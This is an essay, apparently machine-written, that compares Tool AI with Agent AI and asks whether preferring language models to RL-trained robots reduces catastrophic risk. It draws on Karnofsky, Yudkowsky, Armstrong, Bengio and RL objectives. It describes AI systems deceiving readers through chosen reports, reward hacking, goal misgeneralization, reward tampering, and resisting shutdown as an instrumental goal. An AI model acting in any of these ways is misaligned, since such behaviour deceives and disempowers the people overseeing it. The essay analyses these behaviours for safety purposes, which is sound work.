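# Tool AI and Agent AI: Would Favouring Language Models over Robots Trained by Reinforcement Learning Reduce Catastrophic Risk?

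## The proposal and its terms

Tool AI and Agent AI are two designs for an advanced artificial intelligence. A Tool AI works out information or plans and shows them to a person, who decides what to do. An Agent AI chooses and carries out actions itself to pursue a goal. The terms date from 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, then a charity evaluator, argued that a general AI would by default be a tool, as *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* recounts. The distinction matters for safety because a person can reject a Tool AI's bad plan before anyone acts on it, while an Agent AI may be halfway through a bad plan before anyone looks at it.

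Ten years later, the distinction became the basis of a proposal about what AI researchers should build. Some were working on language models, neural networks that first learn to predict text and may get further training. Others used reinforcement learning (RL), a form of training by trial and error in which behaviour that earns more reward becomes more likely. RL was best known for systems that played games or moved robots. The proposal's supporters wanted researchers to focus on language models, which they thought would be a much less dangerous route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities.

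### The 2022 comment

The proposal comes from a comment on LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning and AI risk. In *Confused why a “capabilities research is good for alignment progress” position isn’t discussed more*, posted on 2 June 2022, Kaj Sotala suggested that research into making AI more capable might help safety, because nobody can learn to control an AGI without knowing how one works. The prevailing view on the forum was that capability research does nothing for safety by itself and leads to disaster if safety does not keep pace.

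A user called Razied replied in the discussion below the post that capability research might be good if it went into Tool AI instead of Agent AI. Razied wanted all research effort to move from RL to "things that are easier to use and control, like Language Models", and wanted researchers to treat any system that acts by manipulating the physical world as taboo. Razied also thought safety advocates should ask capability researchers to focus on Tool AI, since persuading them to do that would be a lot easier than getting them to switch to safety work. Razied's reason for the proposal was that humanity would be in far more trouble if the first AGI were a robotic system with RL training and access to the physical world than if it were just a very good language model.

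Razied argued that a language model imitates the text it learned from, writing a continuation of the query and then stopping. Its operators can isolate it from the outside world and reset it before each new question. An open-ended reward maximiser in the physical world would have no such stopping point. Razied expected it to modify itself until it had every ability of the language model, if it predicted that those abilities would bring more reward. Another user objected that a generally intelligent language model sounded like a manipulation machine. Razied replied that people are good at detecting manipulation and that a model would master deep mathematics long before it could fool people on their guard.

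Razied allowed that a very capable language model would still be unsafe because of mesa-optimisers, learned systems that search for ways to reach their own goals, which may differ from the training goal. The comparison therefore concerns only a "weakly superhuman" model. Asked what made a language model "general", Razied answered that the models of the time already were in some sense, given their breadth, and that the crucial part was being human-level or weakly superhuman. Such a model should be able to write a physics textbook, or a correct scientific paper from the abstract alone. To count as "impactful", a model had to be capable of novel research.

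That line fits poorly with what the same user, Razied, later wrote about AI and science in *All of Razied's Comments + Replies*. Razied took the automation of theoretical physics and mathematics as a sign that the end was fairly close, and thought it closer still if AI also ran the experiments, including by controlling robotic arms. If an AI could write non-trivial papers in those fields and humanity was still alive six months later, Razied would put the probability of doom below 1%. In these later remarks, Razied attributes most of the danger to a system's intellectual abilities and treats robots as making it worse, whereas the 2022 comment described a language model at about the same level as "a great tool to have".

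### Prediction and reward

The first stage in building a language model is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a large body of existing text. A program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training algorithm then adjusts the network so that it would have given the actual next token a higher probability. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, which is zero when the probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. Because the text already exists, the model's predictions cannot change which token comes next.

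In RL, a system learns from rewards rather than by copying correct answers. It starts in some state, takes an action, and receives a number, the reward, along with a new state. Stable Lab's *States and Actions* defines a state as everything the system needs to know to make its decision, so that the earlier history adds nothing. For a robot, this might be the angles and speeds of its joints. In practice, the system often has only an observation, such as a camera image, which leaves out part of the state. Its policy, now usually a neural network, is the rule that selects its next action based on what it observes. Training changes the policy to raise the total reward expected over time. If a cleaning robot's reward is the amount of dirt it removes, training strengthens whatever sequences of movements leave less dirt on the floor. Nothing in that reward favours going around a vase that is in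 the way.

Both procedures push a number in one direction. Reward may have no upper limit, while prediction error cannot fall below zero, but Razied calls this difference irrelevant to the danger of RL. If training by reward is more dangerous, the reason has to lie in the behaviour it selects. It can reinforce any action that changes the world in a way that increases reward, including actions that no person ever demonstrated.

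Few language models fall wholly on one side. Post-training, which covers everything after pretraining, often includes RL. Sotala's post used InstructGPT as its example of a language model, which OpenAI had already tuned with RL from human feedback (RLHF), a method that rewards the kinds of answers people rate highly. So the two things the comment contrasted already overlapped in the discussion where it appeared. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a post written three months after OpenAI described its o1 model, restates the proposal more precisely. It proposes that laboratories stay with "pure language modeling" but allows RLHF and similar methods when they make a model more helpful or better aligned without greatly raising its capability. The trend has gone the other way. *AI Safety Report 2026*, heise online's news summary of the International AI Safety Report, describes post-training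 as an increasing focus of work on capability.

### What a system can act on

The comment's taboo depends on the term "action space", which means the set of outputs a system can choose from. OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL* distinguishes discrete action spaces, such as the legal moves in Go, from continuous ones, in which an action is a list of real numbers. The standard continuous example is a robot in the physical world, where each number might set the torque at one joint. A language model's action space is its vocabulary, as Stable Lab notes, and its action at each step is to pick one token.

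A token's effect depends on what receives it. A screen shows it to a reader, a computer may run it as part of a command, and a robot's control software may convert it into a movement. To affect matter directly, a system needs an actuator, a device that turns a signal into physical movement, such as an electric motor or a valve. "Physical action space" therefore partly describes what a network is connected to, which an engineer can change without retraining the network. This makes some cases borderline. A command typed into the control system of a water plant, for example, is digital but also opens a valve. A workable rule is to classify an output by what it causes before any person makes a decision. By that rule, the water plant command counts as physical.

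### Catastrophic risk and its sources

Catastrophic risk here means the chance of mass death or of a permanent loss of human control. It can arise from misaligned goals, where a system pursues something its makers did not intend; from misuse, where a person directs a system that works as designed towards harm; or from accidents, where an error or breakdown causes harm with no bad goal behind it. The International AI Safety Report uses its own three categories for the risks of general-purpose AI, and heise online lists misuse first among them.

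Razied's argument is almost exclusively about misaligned goals, which limits its scope. Putting a language model in a box and resetting it between questions may restrain a model with aims of its own, but it does not stop an operator from asking the boxed model how to make a weapon. Accidents give some reason to favour language models, because robots injure people more readily than text does, but a robot accident would be catastrophic only if it involved great numbers of machines or a very dangerous setting.

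### Six cases

How a system is trained and how it acts vary independently, so a grid can classify systems by both. The rows divide systems by whether they gained their abilities through prediction alone or with substantial use of reward. The columns divide them by where their output goes.

| | Text shown to a person | Digital tools | Physical actuators |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prediction** | GPT-3, as OpenAI first offered it in 2020 | GPT-3 connected to a command line, 2020 | RT-2, Google DeepMind's robot model of 2023 |
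| **Reward** | OpenAI's o1, answering questions | Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent | Dactyl, OpenAI's robot hand of 2018 |

GPT-3 was a text predictor trained without RL. It appears twice because users soon changed what it could access. A commenter under *AGI isn't just a technology* recalls that in June 2020 someone took only a few weeks to connect OpenAI's model to a command line and try to make it run autonomously. The same commenter says that language models can usefully control robots without extra training. RT-2 did have extra training. It learned from images, text and recordings of robots at work, and it predicts the next movement much as a language model predicts the next word. It is therefore a robot trained without rewards, a combination the comment doesn't cover.

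In the lower row, o1 was pretrained like any language model and then trained further with RL. Claude Code shows how much digital tools can now do. In a lecture on tool use, Lambert traces the practice from models that could call a calculator to agents that respond to a single user request by reading files, editing them and running tests in a long chain of steps. Dactyl comes closest to the system that Razied feared, though it is too limited to be dangerous. It learned by RL in a simulator to turn a block in its fingers and then did so with a real hand.

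The comment compares the top left cell with the bottom right. Between those corners both the training method and the action space change, so the comparison cannot tell which of them makes the difference. A route through o1's cell separates them:

danger of RL robot − danger of text predictor = (danger of RL robot − danger of RL text model) + (danger of RL text model − danger of text predictor)

The bracket with the robot in it measures how much danger physical action adds to a system already trained by reward. The other measures how much reward training adds when the output is only text. In an invented example, the text predictor scores 1 for danger and the RL robot scores 10. If an RL text model scores 9 and a robot trained by prediction scores 2, most of the danger comes from reward training, and a taboo on robots achieves little. If those two scores are swapped, the taboo removes most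 of the danger and the campaign against RL achieves little. If both score 2, the danger comes from the combination, and giving up either reward training or robots would be enough. Razied's claim about the first AGI is true in all three cases, but each case calls for a different policy.

The comment also compares systems with different capabilities. Its language model is weakly superhuman, while its reward maximiser can improve itself without any stated limit. Only the language model is kept in a box and loses its memory after each question, though an operator could do the same to an RL system that outputs text. Some of the safety that Razied credits to language models may therefore come from these restrictions.

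### Four premises

For the proposal to reduce catastrophic risk as its author hoped, four separate claims have to hold.

1. Prediction yields safer systems than reward does, at equal capability and with the same outputs. This is a comparison between the rows of the grid, and the case for leaving RL depends on it.
2. Physical action adds serious danger beyond what a system could do through text and digital tools. This compares the columns. If a capable system can do most of its damage through a network connection or by persuading people, a taboo on robots leaves most of the risk in place.
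3. Language models stay tools. Another participant in Sotala's thread agreed with Razied that a giant language model would not run out of control by itself, because it optimises for nothing except the next token, and thought the danger would come from trying to make it into an agent. The safety of the top left cell is worth little if developers routinely move their models out of it.
4. Research can be redirected. Razied's support for this is a comparison of two tasks in persuasion, of which a change of focus is said to be much the easier. It could be easier and still fail, because the researchers who agree to leave RL do not bind the ones who stay, and a laboratory that changes course for a year can change back when reward training starts to pay.

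## What distinguishes a tool from an agent

Checking whether language models stay tools requires a way to tell a tool from an agent. Karnofsky offered one while deciding whether donors should support the Singularity Institute, which hoped to design a "Friendly" AI, meaning one whose goals fit what humans want. Karnofsky discussed the idea in a phone call and five weeks of emails with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Tallinn doubted that the proposed system would be safe. A year later, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) faulted the institute for neglecting the distinction.

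### Reporting a plan or executing it

In Karnofsky's account, tools and agents start with the same step. Both calculate, from the data they have, which action would maximise some parameter. A tool then summarises the calculation for its user, including what the action would probably lead to and which other actions scored well. An agent executes the action. In symbols, both look for

a* = the action a in A that makes U(f(a, D)) largest

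where A is the set of possible actions, D is the data, f predicts the outcome of an action and U scores that outcome.

Karnofsky modelled his idea of a tool on Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and ask again. Some programs can run as either a tool or an agent. IBM's Watson spoke its answers on the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, but it could instead have listed its top candidates with a score for each. Karnofsky's argument depends on programmers being able to separate the calculation from the execution, so that they can leave the execution code out.

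He also responded to the objection that gathering data is itself an action. He said that a tool takes its data as fixed, and that when more data would help, it can recommend collecting some and leave the decision to a person.

In the emails, Karnofsky wrote the design out as a short program, a general-purpose Google Maps. With simpler names, it runs like this:

```
score = build_scoring_rule(user_request)
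for each action in possible_actions:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    value = score(outcome)
    if value > best_value:
        best_value = value
        best_action = action
report(best_action)
```

The first line turns the user's request into a rule for scoring outcomes, which Karnofsky thought would take only a human-level understanding of what the speaker wants. The loop goes through a fixed list of actions. For each one, `predict` computes the outcome and the next line scores it. The `if` block keeps the action only if it beats the best so far. Suppose three routes would take 40, 35 and 50 minutes, and the score is minus the number of minutes. The loop keeps the first route, replaces it with the second and ignores the third. Finally, `report` breaks the winning plan into parts and shows what the program predicts at different times and under different assumptions.

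Karnofsky thought that only `predict` had to go beyond what people and computers could already do. He pictured the human method of prediction running on better hardware, with more data than any person could process. When he asked Tallinn which function was worrying, Tallinn picked `predict`. Tallinn had earlier warned that a powerful system might do damage just by working out an answer, for instance by turning the planet into computing hardware.

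Changing the last line from `report` to `execute` makes the program an agent. Tallinn pointed out that nobody has to edit the program, because a trivial "master" program could repeatedly query the predictor and act on each answer. In his example, the master program repeatedly queries the predictor for which data packets to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that adding such a loop would probably be easy, but he was less sure that a program limited to sending packets could do as much as a well-funded person.

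He also conceded that the tool would be enormously dangerous even without a loop, because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted. He worried more about a person using it to take over the world than about someone wiring it to a runaway optimiser. The design is meant to address misaligned goals, and its inventor did not expect it to prevent misuse.

### Tools and oracles

Tallinn introduced a classification from a book that the philosopher Nick Bostrom was then writing, in which an oracle answers questions, a genie fulfils wishes, and a sovereign has an open-ended mandate to operate in the world. Karnofsky's program is an oracle by that classification, and he called it one in the emails.

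In the 2012 essay, Karnofsky distinguished tool AI from "oracle AI". The institute's writers usually used the latter term for an AI with its own goals that its operators keep in a box, or for an AI carefully designed to have the goal of answering helpfully. Karnofsky's tool has no overarching goal, so boxing it would serve no purpose. It might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect deliberate deception.

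Razied's 2022 comment drew on both ideas. The language model it describes is close to Karnofsky's tool, while the isolation and resets are precautions for an oracle that may have goals. The precautions add little protection against misaligned goals if the model is in fact such a tool, but safety depends largely on them if it is not.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012) answered for the institute in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He argued that a machine that only shows people plans sounds simple in English but becomes alarming once someone tries to specify it. He listed four things the program must do that Karnofsky had not explained: understand what the user wants, model the world well enough to predict consequences, find a good plan without examining every possible one, and explain the plan to the user.

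Karnofsky's program loops through all possible actions, which no computer can do, so it skips the problem of planning. Even Google Maps doesn't check every route. Yudkowsky compared the problem to the Rubik's Cube, where anyone can count the moves in a given solution but finding the shortest is very hard. Mathematicians took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. They did it by studying the structure of the puzzle and inventing new algorithms. To outdo them, a tool would need to do original research and write its own code. The plan it found would also depend partly on what its search method could easily invent, not only on the user's goal.

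Explaining the plan is no easier. If Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, recommends a pawn move, the full explanation is a tree of billions of possible continuations. A tool might likewise output a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, when no human can verify unaided that the protein will fold as predicted. A laboratory can make the protein and test it on cells before any patient takes it, so this example is less worrying than it looks. The difficulty is much greater when people cannot test a plan in stages, because they must either trust the prediction or do without the plan.

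Yudkowsky argued that requiring plans people can understand is not enough, because a machine could still choose what to report for its effect on the reader. He used an example from a commenter called Viliam_Bur, in which a patient asks a machine for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine predicts that the patient will commit suicide if told that death is certain and near, so it reports this and says the report is 99.999% reliable. The patient's suicide gets rid of the disease at no treatment cost and makes the report true.

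Changing the criterion creates a different problem. If the machine selects reports by how accurate the reader's beliefs are after reading them, a self-fulfilling prophecy scores well. If it selects them by how good the outcome is, a useful falsehood can score higher than the truth. If it selects them by how happy the reader becomes, it tends to favour reports that persuade the reader to take drugs.

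Karnofsky replied to this in the comments by proposing a tool version of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical specification of an ideal agent. The program would compute AIXI's best policy and print it using a fixed procedure not driven by any scoring rule. A second fixed procedure would answer questions about the policy's effects. If nothing selects the report's wording for its effects, nothing favours the fatal prophecy over a plain answer.

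Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could write such procedures. AIXI predicts its own sensory input using every possible program, and people would have no idea what those programs represent. A report of a plan's effects also has to leave out almost all of them. If a plan frees up computer storage by overwriting everyone's music, whether the report mentions the music depends on whether the machine knows that people value it. Karnofsky countered that nobody could read Google Maps' raw calculations either, yet the route map makes its predictions clear. Yudkowsky thought Google Maps was far too simple to support the comparison.

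A fixed `report` would not remove the danger if it is already present in `predict`. A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* noticed that `predict` could estimate either what happens if people carry out the action or what happens if the computer outputs it. In the second case, the predicted outcome includes how people react to the output, so the loop favours whichever output influences its readers towards the best-scoring outcome, however plainly the last line prints it. The line `predict(action, data)` does not restrict the function to the first kind of prediction, so a designer would have to enforce that separately.

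Karnofsky later became less confident in the tool approach, though he still thought tools had some potential. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* (Open Philanthropy, 2016), he wrote that RL may make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool. He also wrote that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a program reaches its results. This matters for the separation he had relied on, because a neural network can turn an observation directly into an action without producing a list of scored options for a person to inspect.

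### What applies to a system that predicts text

A language model that has only been pretrained has no step that scores outcomes. It predicts the next token without comparing what the patient would do after reading one answer or another. The cheapest-cure failure, like the problem with searching over plans, requires a system that searches over reports or plans by their effects, so it applies to a planner and does not follow from text prediction.

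Both are difficult to check, since a language model can write out a protein sequence or a thousand-step plan that no reader can follow. A text predictor also has a weakness that Karnofsky's tool was supposed to lack, because it produces what a writer would probably have put next rather than its best estimate of what would happen. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that the writers were people with goals, so a model that imitates them may produce the words of someone pursuing a goal, including by deception.

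Developers can add search back to a language model, for example with a program that samples a hundred answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. Such a program runs Karnofsky's loop, with the model supplying the candidates. RLHF applies a related kind of selection during training, where the score is the approval of the people who read the answers. This is close to the reader-happiness criterion that Yudkowsky criticised, although the raters judge the answer itself and not what happens to a patient afterwards.

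People disagree about whether a powerful search is already a goal. In *Superintelligence 16 tool AIs*, a reading-group discussion of Bostrom's book, one reading of his argument is that a strong enough search process more or less amounts to a goal, which would give tools the problems of agents. The discussion also offers a counterexample, the general-purpose constraint solver, which looks for values that meet a list of conditions. Its users can be fairly sure that no agent will emerge while it runs. A commenter on *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* took a view closer to Bostrom's. The commenter argued that once a system makes better plans than people do for changing the world, it hardly matters whether it has actuators, because its useful answers are the ones that let people steer the future towards a narrow target.

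The two examples differ in what the search covers. A constraint solver works on conditions that someone wrote down, and those conditions do not describe its user. A planner that models the whole world also models the person reading its plans, which gives it a way to exploit that person's reactions. A search over timetables or circuit layouts would not have this ability, even if it were made stronger.

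### A plan to become an agent

In *Tools want to become agents* (2014), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that a tool's own advice could turn it into an agent. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available. The best plan would use those resources most effectively, and they include the AI itself, which may be the most capable of them. For almost any goal, then, the best plan would be to make the tool an agent with that goal, and this plan becomes better as the tool gets smarter.

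The plan could turn the tool into an agent without openly saying so. The conversion could be a side effect of a complicated scheme, or the plan could involve copying the tool's software into an agent design. The plan could also arrange for people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice, which would require no change to the software. If people approve every plan without reading it, the tool is in practice an agent that acts through them.

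A commenter objected that a system able to plan its own conversion into an agent is already an agent by definition. Another replied that the system might only be listing plans by quality, one of which is "use this software as an agent". The reply is correct under Karnofsky's test, because a system that only ranks and displays plans has not executed any of them. The objection holds only if agency is defined to include certain kinds of planning.

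The discussion also produced an example of how ranking could lead to deception. A tool scores plans by their chance of success if people adopt them. Plan A would make the tool an agent, and its description is honest. Plan B would do the same thing, but its description says it will give everyone a hug and a pony. People who read plan A would stop it, while nobody would object to plan B until it was too late. If A had a 10% chance of success and B had an 80% chance (both numbers are invented), the tool would propose B without any intention to lie. As in the cheapest-cure example, this requires the tool to score the description together with the plan and predict how readers will respond.

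Other commenters thought the argument proved less than its title suggests. Asking Google Maps for directions, for example, sets a task with a natural end that doesn't require an agent. One defender answered that telling a system to suggest a plan and stop does not prevent the plan from being a conversion. Another participant saw no reason for a tool to deceive people, because asking directly for more freedom is usually a more efficient way to cure cancer than an elaborate deception. The thread did not settle how far these toy cases apply to real systems.

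Armstrong's argument applies only to systems that rank plans, not to a bare text predictor, which would recommend being turned into an agent only if that were a likely continuation of the text. But people connected GPT-3 to a command line in 2020 without needing any advice from the model. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, attributes the pressure towards agents to their greater usefulness.

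### Three components of agency

Karnofsky's test is whether the system executes the action it has selected. Bengio and colleagues instead divide agency into three components.

The first is affordances, the actions a system can take and the changes it can make with them. In the paper's account, a person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but paralysed, may be very intelligent but has no affordances. An AI confined to an isolated computer still has some, because it can influence its operators.

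The second is goal-directedness, which means preferring one outcome in the world to another when all else is equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier that learns to give accurate probabilities for what it observes is not, because the data determine the correct answer, but it would acquire a preference if its designers arbitrarily gave one class double weight. By the same reasoning, a language model trained only to match human text is not goal-directed, though post-training on instructions and human ratings typically makes it so. Even without post-training, a user can turn the model into a goal-directed system by writing a goal into the prompt and having a program carry out whatever the model writes next. To keep pursuing a goal, a system must also retain it in its memory or input.

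The last component is intelligence, which covers knowledge and the ability to learn and reason. Bengio and colleagues hold that a system needs all three components to pose the dangers of losing human control, so removing any one would deal with most of those risks. Their proposed design for a safer AI removes goal-directedness and also restricts affordances.

Agency comes in degrees because each of its three components does. A system can have two available actions or millions, pursue a goal for one move or for a year, and know only about roads or about almost everything. A system with more of every component than another is more of an agent, but the definition gives no way to rank two systems if one has wider affordances and the other more intelligence. Any line between agents and non-agents is also partly a matter of choice.

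The two accounts disagree about Karnofsky's program. He thought it a category error to say that such a program wants anything. But its scoring rule ranks outcomes in the world, which is what Bengio and colleagues mean by goal-directedness, at least until the run ends and the rule disappears. Deleting the `execute` line reduces the program's affordances but doesn't change how it scores outcomes. A text predictor differs from an agent because it has no such scoring rule.

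### Five test cases

The table applies both accounts to familiar systems. Its last column records whether the system controls an actuator.

| | Who carries out the output | Affordances | Goal-directedness | Intelligence | Actuator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chess engine** | A person in analysis; the engine in online play | Legal moves | Strong, for one game | High, in chess only | No |
| **Chatbot** | The reader | Text shown to a person | Some, from post-training | Broad | No |
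| **Coding agent** | The system | Files and computer commands | Strong, for one task | Broad | No |
| **Thermostat** | The system | Heating on or off | One preferred temperature | Almost none | Yes |
| **Factory robot arm** | The system | Powerful movements in a small space | None, if it repeats a fixed sequence | Almost none | Yes |

Karnofsky's test depends little on what goes on inside a system. The chess engine does the same calculation whether a player studies its suggested move or it plays the move online, but it is a tool in the first case and an agent in the second. In both cases it prefers winning, and it is harmless because it knows about and can act on nothing beyond the chessboard. A chatbot is a tool by Karnofsky's test as long as a person decides what to do with its answers. The same model becomes a coding agent when software runs the commands it writes, and it is then an agent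 by both accounts.

The thermostat is harder to classify. It acts without human approval and steers the room towards one temperature, but all it does is compare two temperatures. Commenters on Armstrong's post disagreed about such devices. One said that neither an air conditioner with a thermostat nor a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, is an agent, while another replied that the Roomba is a textbook example of one. Both can be right if agency comes in degrees. The thermostat has a little goal-directedness and hardly any of the other two components.

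Yudkowsky used factory robots to show that most software does not wait for human approval. He wrote that these robots are not bracelets with blinking lights that suggest movements to a worker. An arm that repeats a programmed sequence of welds carries out actions, so it is not a tool in Karnofsky's sense. But an engineer selected those actions beforehand, and the arm will repeat them even if the car body is missing. It therefore fits neither of Karnofsky's categories. If engineers gave the same arm a camera and trained it by RL to maximise the number of finished welds, it would become an agent with no change to its motors.

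Having a body and being an agent are therefore different properties. The coding agent is the clearest agent in the table even though it has no body, and the fixed-sequence arm pursues no goal, however powerful its body is. Applied literally, a taboo on machines that manipulate the physical world would forbid the arm and the thermostat but permit the coding agent.

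## Learning to predict and learning to get reward

A system's body is little evidence of whether it pursues a goal, so the case for abandoning RL has to depend on how training affects a network. Razied's premise is that, all else being equal, training a network to predict is safer than training it to get reward.

### The two objectives

Both kinds of training adjust the numbers inside a network, which researchers write together as θ. They adjust them for different purposes:

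- Prediction makes L(θ) = −E[log π(x)] as small as possible, where x comes from text that people wrote.
- RL makes J(θ) = E[r(x)] as large as possible, where x comes from the network itself.

Here π(x) is the probability the network gives to a text x, r(x) is the reward for producing that text, and E stands for an average over many texts.

Suppose 70% of people answer a certain question with A and 30% with B. A predictor's average loss is smallest, at 0.61, when it gives A a probability of 70% and B 30%. If it rules out B, its average loss becomes infinite. If A instead earns a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0.9, a network that keeps to the human proportions earns 0.97 on average, while one that always answers A earns 1. RL therefore pushes the network towards always answering A. More generally, RL favours whatever scores best, even by a small margin, whereas prediction trains a network to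 reproduce the whole range of what people write.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls this distribution collapse. It would happen even if the reward measured human preferences perfectly. Researchers have seen it in translation, summarisation and story generation, where tuned models become less fluent and less varied.

Prediction loss also penalises a predictor heavily for ruling out something that people do write, but only slightly for allowing something that they don't. If a predictor reserves 1% of its probability for continuations that nobody would ever write, its average loss rises by only 0.01. Pretraining therefore gives such continuations a low probability, but not zero.

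### Strategies that are rare in the data

The main argument for the premise follows from these objectives. Suppose a company wants to raise its customer-satisfaction score. Nearly all the advice people have written on this is about better products, faster replies or refunds. If one writer in a million recommends deleting the bad reviews, about one in a million of a well-trained predictor's answers will contain that recommendation.

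An equally able network whose reward is the measured score behaves differently. The first time it happens to try deletion, the score jumps and training makes deletion more likely. The network then tries deletion more often, and each success reinforces the tendency. The reward doesn't depend on how many people would have recommended deletion.

The protection has limits. A predictor's probabilities depend on the prompt, and in a thriller about a corrupt company, deleting the reviews may be the most likely next step. A model that answers a billion questions a day would also give one-in-a-million advice a thousand times a day. But those thousand answers would be unconnected, whereas a reward-trained system that had learned the trick would use it whenever doing so increased its reward.

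### How reward training goes wrong

Reward misspecification occurs when the reward does not match what the designers want. Bengio and colleagues compare the problem to writing a law without loopholes, which is hard because people who gain from a loophole work to find one. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) trained a system that found a loophole in its reward. They used the language model Mixtral to write a conversation between a teacher and a student, and tuned the teacher's part by RL. A second program rewarded the teacher with a score from 0 to 1 for how positive each of the student's replies sounded.

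The system could have earned a decent reward by being an encouraging teacher, but it learned to say nothing. The student tended to answer silence with silence, and the scoring program rated an empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. Because the conversation ended after 256 tokens, empty exchanges fitted in many more rewards than a real discussion. Some of the teachers switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. This is reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

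Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the reward is right. The system learns a goal that produces the intended behaviour throughout training but different behaviour later. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues described an example from CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the trained agent often ran past it to the right-hand end, still avoiding obstacles skilfully. Going right had earned exactly the same reward in training as getting the coin, so nothing in training had favoured the intended goal.

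Predictors can also learn the wrong rule from their data. The result is usually a bad prediction, which is less dangerous than skilled pursuit of the wrong outcome.

The third problem is instrumental goals, which a system pursues because they help it achieve almost any other goal. A system that earns reward over a long period earns nothing more once someone switches it off, so staying on helps it earn more, whatever the reward is for. Bengio and colleagues also describe reward tampering, in which a system takes control of the mechanism that issues its rewards. They write that if tampering is possible, the best strategy for maximising reward is for the system to tamper and then protect itself from interference.

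That result concerns systems that maximise reward perfectly, which real ones do not. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) studied the effect of reward training on a real language model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. They took 16 versions from successive points in its post-training and gave each the same 76 tasks, on themes such as evading shutdown, making copies of itself and hiding unwanted behaviour. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer showed instrumental reasoning.

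The rate was 25% after the model had trained on example answers, and it rose to 38% after a stage that used pairs of better and worse answers. The next stage was RL on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics and code. The rate peaked at 46% near step 200 of this stage and fell to 12% by the end. In preliminary results for a larger version of the model, the rate also fell, from 36% before the preference and RL stages to 22% after them.

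This counts against the idea that more reward training always means more power-seeking, but the test was narrow. A second judge agreed with GPT-4o on only 69% of answers on average, and on 55% at the peak. The tasks measured what the model wrote, which may differ from what it would do. Even the earliest of the 16 versions had gone through some post-training, so none was a pure predictor. The rewards were for short, self-contained problems, where acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown would not have helped. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that this kind of RL may narrow a model's behaviour around the reasoning that earns reward, without creating the open-ended pressure towards power that broader RL might.

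### Goals that come from the text

The first objection to the premise is that the training text was written by people, who have goals. Bengio and colleagues point out that a model might pick up an ordinary instinct for self-preservation from it. This instinct is harmless enough in a person, but an AI could run many copies of itself that exchange information much faster than people can.

A pseudonymous writer called janus set out simulator theory on LessWrong in 2022. In the version in *Simulators vs Agents*, a language model has no goals itself but simulates patterns in text, which can include people with goals. A simulated person's goals disappear when the text changes. For example, the same model continues a swindler's email with a plausible lie and a laboratory report with a measurement.

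On this view, a model may behave well only because it is simulating someone who behaves well, and a different prompt could make it simulate a dangerous character. The rarity argument is weak here, because liars and murderous robots are common in human writing.

How dangerous such a character could be depends partly on its abilities. If the model only imitates, its villain should be about as clever as human authors can make one. Yudkowsky has argued that predicting text can take more ability than writing it. A scientist writing up an experiment copies down the results, but a model predicting the paper has to work out what they will be. A perfect predictor would therefore need to be far more capable than the people it learned from. That could make its simulated characters more dangerous too, though it would not give the predictor itself a goal.

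Another objection is that training may produce networks with goals of their own, the mesa-optimisers that Razied also worried about. To predict what a chess player or a general will do next, a network may need to develop some ability to plan, which it might come to use for its own goals. The loss cannot rule this out, because two networks that predict equally well get the same loss even if one has hidden goals.

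The same is true of reward, but RL strengthens the pursuit of outcomes whenever this increases reward, whereas pursuing an outcome in the world cannot improve a prediction of text that already exists. The objection shows that prediction may fail to prevent internal goals, but it gives no reason to think that prediction creates them as readily as reward does.

### Keeping the reward maximiser close to the predictor

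Developers who tune language models by RL usually combine the two objectives. They start with a trained network, the base policy π₀, and subtract a penalty for moving away from it. The tuned policy π then maximises

E[r(x)] − β × KL(π‖π₀)

The KL divergence measures how much the tuned policy π differs from the base policy π₀. It is the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over the tuned policy's outputs, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. The number β sets how much extra reward is needed to justify a given departure from the base policy. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the same objective covers RL from human preferences and RL on checkable answers, which differ only in where the reward comes from.

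The best policy for this objective has an exact formula, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. For each output, the derivative of the objective has to be zero, with a term λ added to make the probabilities sum to 1:

r(x) − β × (log(π(x)/π₀(x)) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(x) gives

π(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. Physicists know this exponential form as the Boltzmann distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) finds that researchers who tune language models largely rediscovered it for themselves.

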